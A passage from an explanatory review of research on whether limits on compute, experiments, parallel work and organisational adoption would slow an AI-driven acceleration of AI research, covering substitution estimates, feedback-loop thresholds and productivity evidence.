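The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never release. Experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. Even so, OpenAI could have afforded a much larger final run but chose to spend the money on finding out what to train. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, which fits MiniMax's figure but not Z.ai's.

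Whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments is much harder to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, σ should be high:

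ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current model, and measured research compute by how many of these experiments it could run. Under this assumption, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes the two inputs almost perfect complements.

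Both results come from the same 27 yearly records. To see how, suppose that a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, so a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, the company has shifted its spending toward an input that became cheaper, which is what happens with substitutes. If compute is measured in full-scale experiments, the input became more expensive and the company still spent more on it, presumably because it couldn't do without it.

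The right way to count depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The Marin Community accurately predicted the loss of a large run from runs less than a three-hundredth of its size, which suggests that small experiments can be enough. But Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many improvements that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. The true value is probably between the two estimates, which are on either side of the critical value of 1.

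The data aren't good enough to narrow down the answer. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research compute was about nine times the compute used for final training runs, though they define research compute more broadly. A constant error wouldn't matter, but if the ratio of research to training compute changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

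A direct experiment would be more convincing, as Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. A less expensive option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

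### When AI does the research

Whether compute is the main bottleneck matters most if AI systems take over research, because the supply of researchers could then grow extremely fast while the supply of chips did not. Whitfill and Wu calculate that if researchers and compute are complements, the growth in researchers would lead to runaway progress only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

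Better algorithms might get around this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. This fails if every experiment has to match the best current model, because better algorithms raise that standard as fast as they reduce the compute needed.

Cunningham and colleagues set out a more general condition. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in human staff or compute. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if:

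return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Capability is measured here in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first term, the return to research, is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. The last term, the capability gained from greater efficiency, is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, so each point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. At that threshold, doubling efficiency makes AI capable enough to roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep progress at the same pace.

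The observed productivity gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

This comparison is uncertain. The staff's estimate comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is too high. On the other hand, 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful for research. If half of the improvement (one of the two doublings) came with the last four points, the recent figure would be 19 percent.

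The threshold could be wrong too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the observed figure. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort without matching growth in results would raise the threshold again.

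Even an acceleration that met the condition might not last. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Further progress then depends on the process that AI hasn't improved. Also, some gains from better algorithms appear only in larger training runs, so those gains would run out if training compute stopped growing.

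### Better researchers or more of them

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that the previous model combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of AI researchers are held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more and more tasks. Runaway progress requires the return to research to exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency.

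Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. That share depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases.

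The estimate for capability relies on the strong assumption that the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's tests are a guide to research work in general. From these lengths, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The tests consist mostly of software tasks with clear answers, so the remaining work may be harder to automate than the estimate suggests. The model also leaves out experimental and training compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the process.

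Automated researchers might need fewer experiments if they chose them better than people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

Choosing experiments better could loosen the limit that a fixed stock of chips sets on automated research. Even if researchers and experiments are perfect complements, a researcher who learns twice as much from each FLOP has in effect doubled the supply of experiments. But some ideas work only at very large scale, and testing them still requires a very large run.

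Time is another limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. If an improvement takes ten rounds of one week each, a million researchers can test more ideas in every round but still need ten weeks. They must also avoid duplicating one another's work, which is harder when they are copies of one model and share its biases. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology, but thinks its timing depends on how fast AI systems get better at dividing up work, which hardly anyone has studied.

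### Limits on impact

All of these limits concern what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society depends more on how quickly people and organisations change. They expect the largest effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve quickly. They note that electricity made factories much more productive only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

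Suppose a project takes a company twelve months, three for analysis and nine for approvals, negotiations and physical work. If AI does the analysis instantly, the project still takes nine months, and a model trained with a hundred times as much compute would not shorten it further. To save more time, the company would have to reorganise the other work, which may require new rules, new contracts and staff who trust the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years.

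Some of the delay comes from limits on AI capability. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Better data or training might remove that shortfall, but organisational delays such as a slow approval process would remain even if AI did every task perfectly.

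AI developers face fewer of these organisational obstacles in their own research, because their agents can write code and run experiments without waiting for hospitals, banks or regulators to change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Capability could therefore advance quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

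Slow adoption could eventually hold back capability, because customers' payments help fund the next generation of chips and training runs. For now this effect is weak, because investors provide most of the money that AI developers spend.
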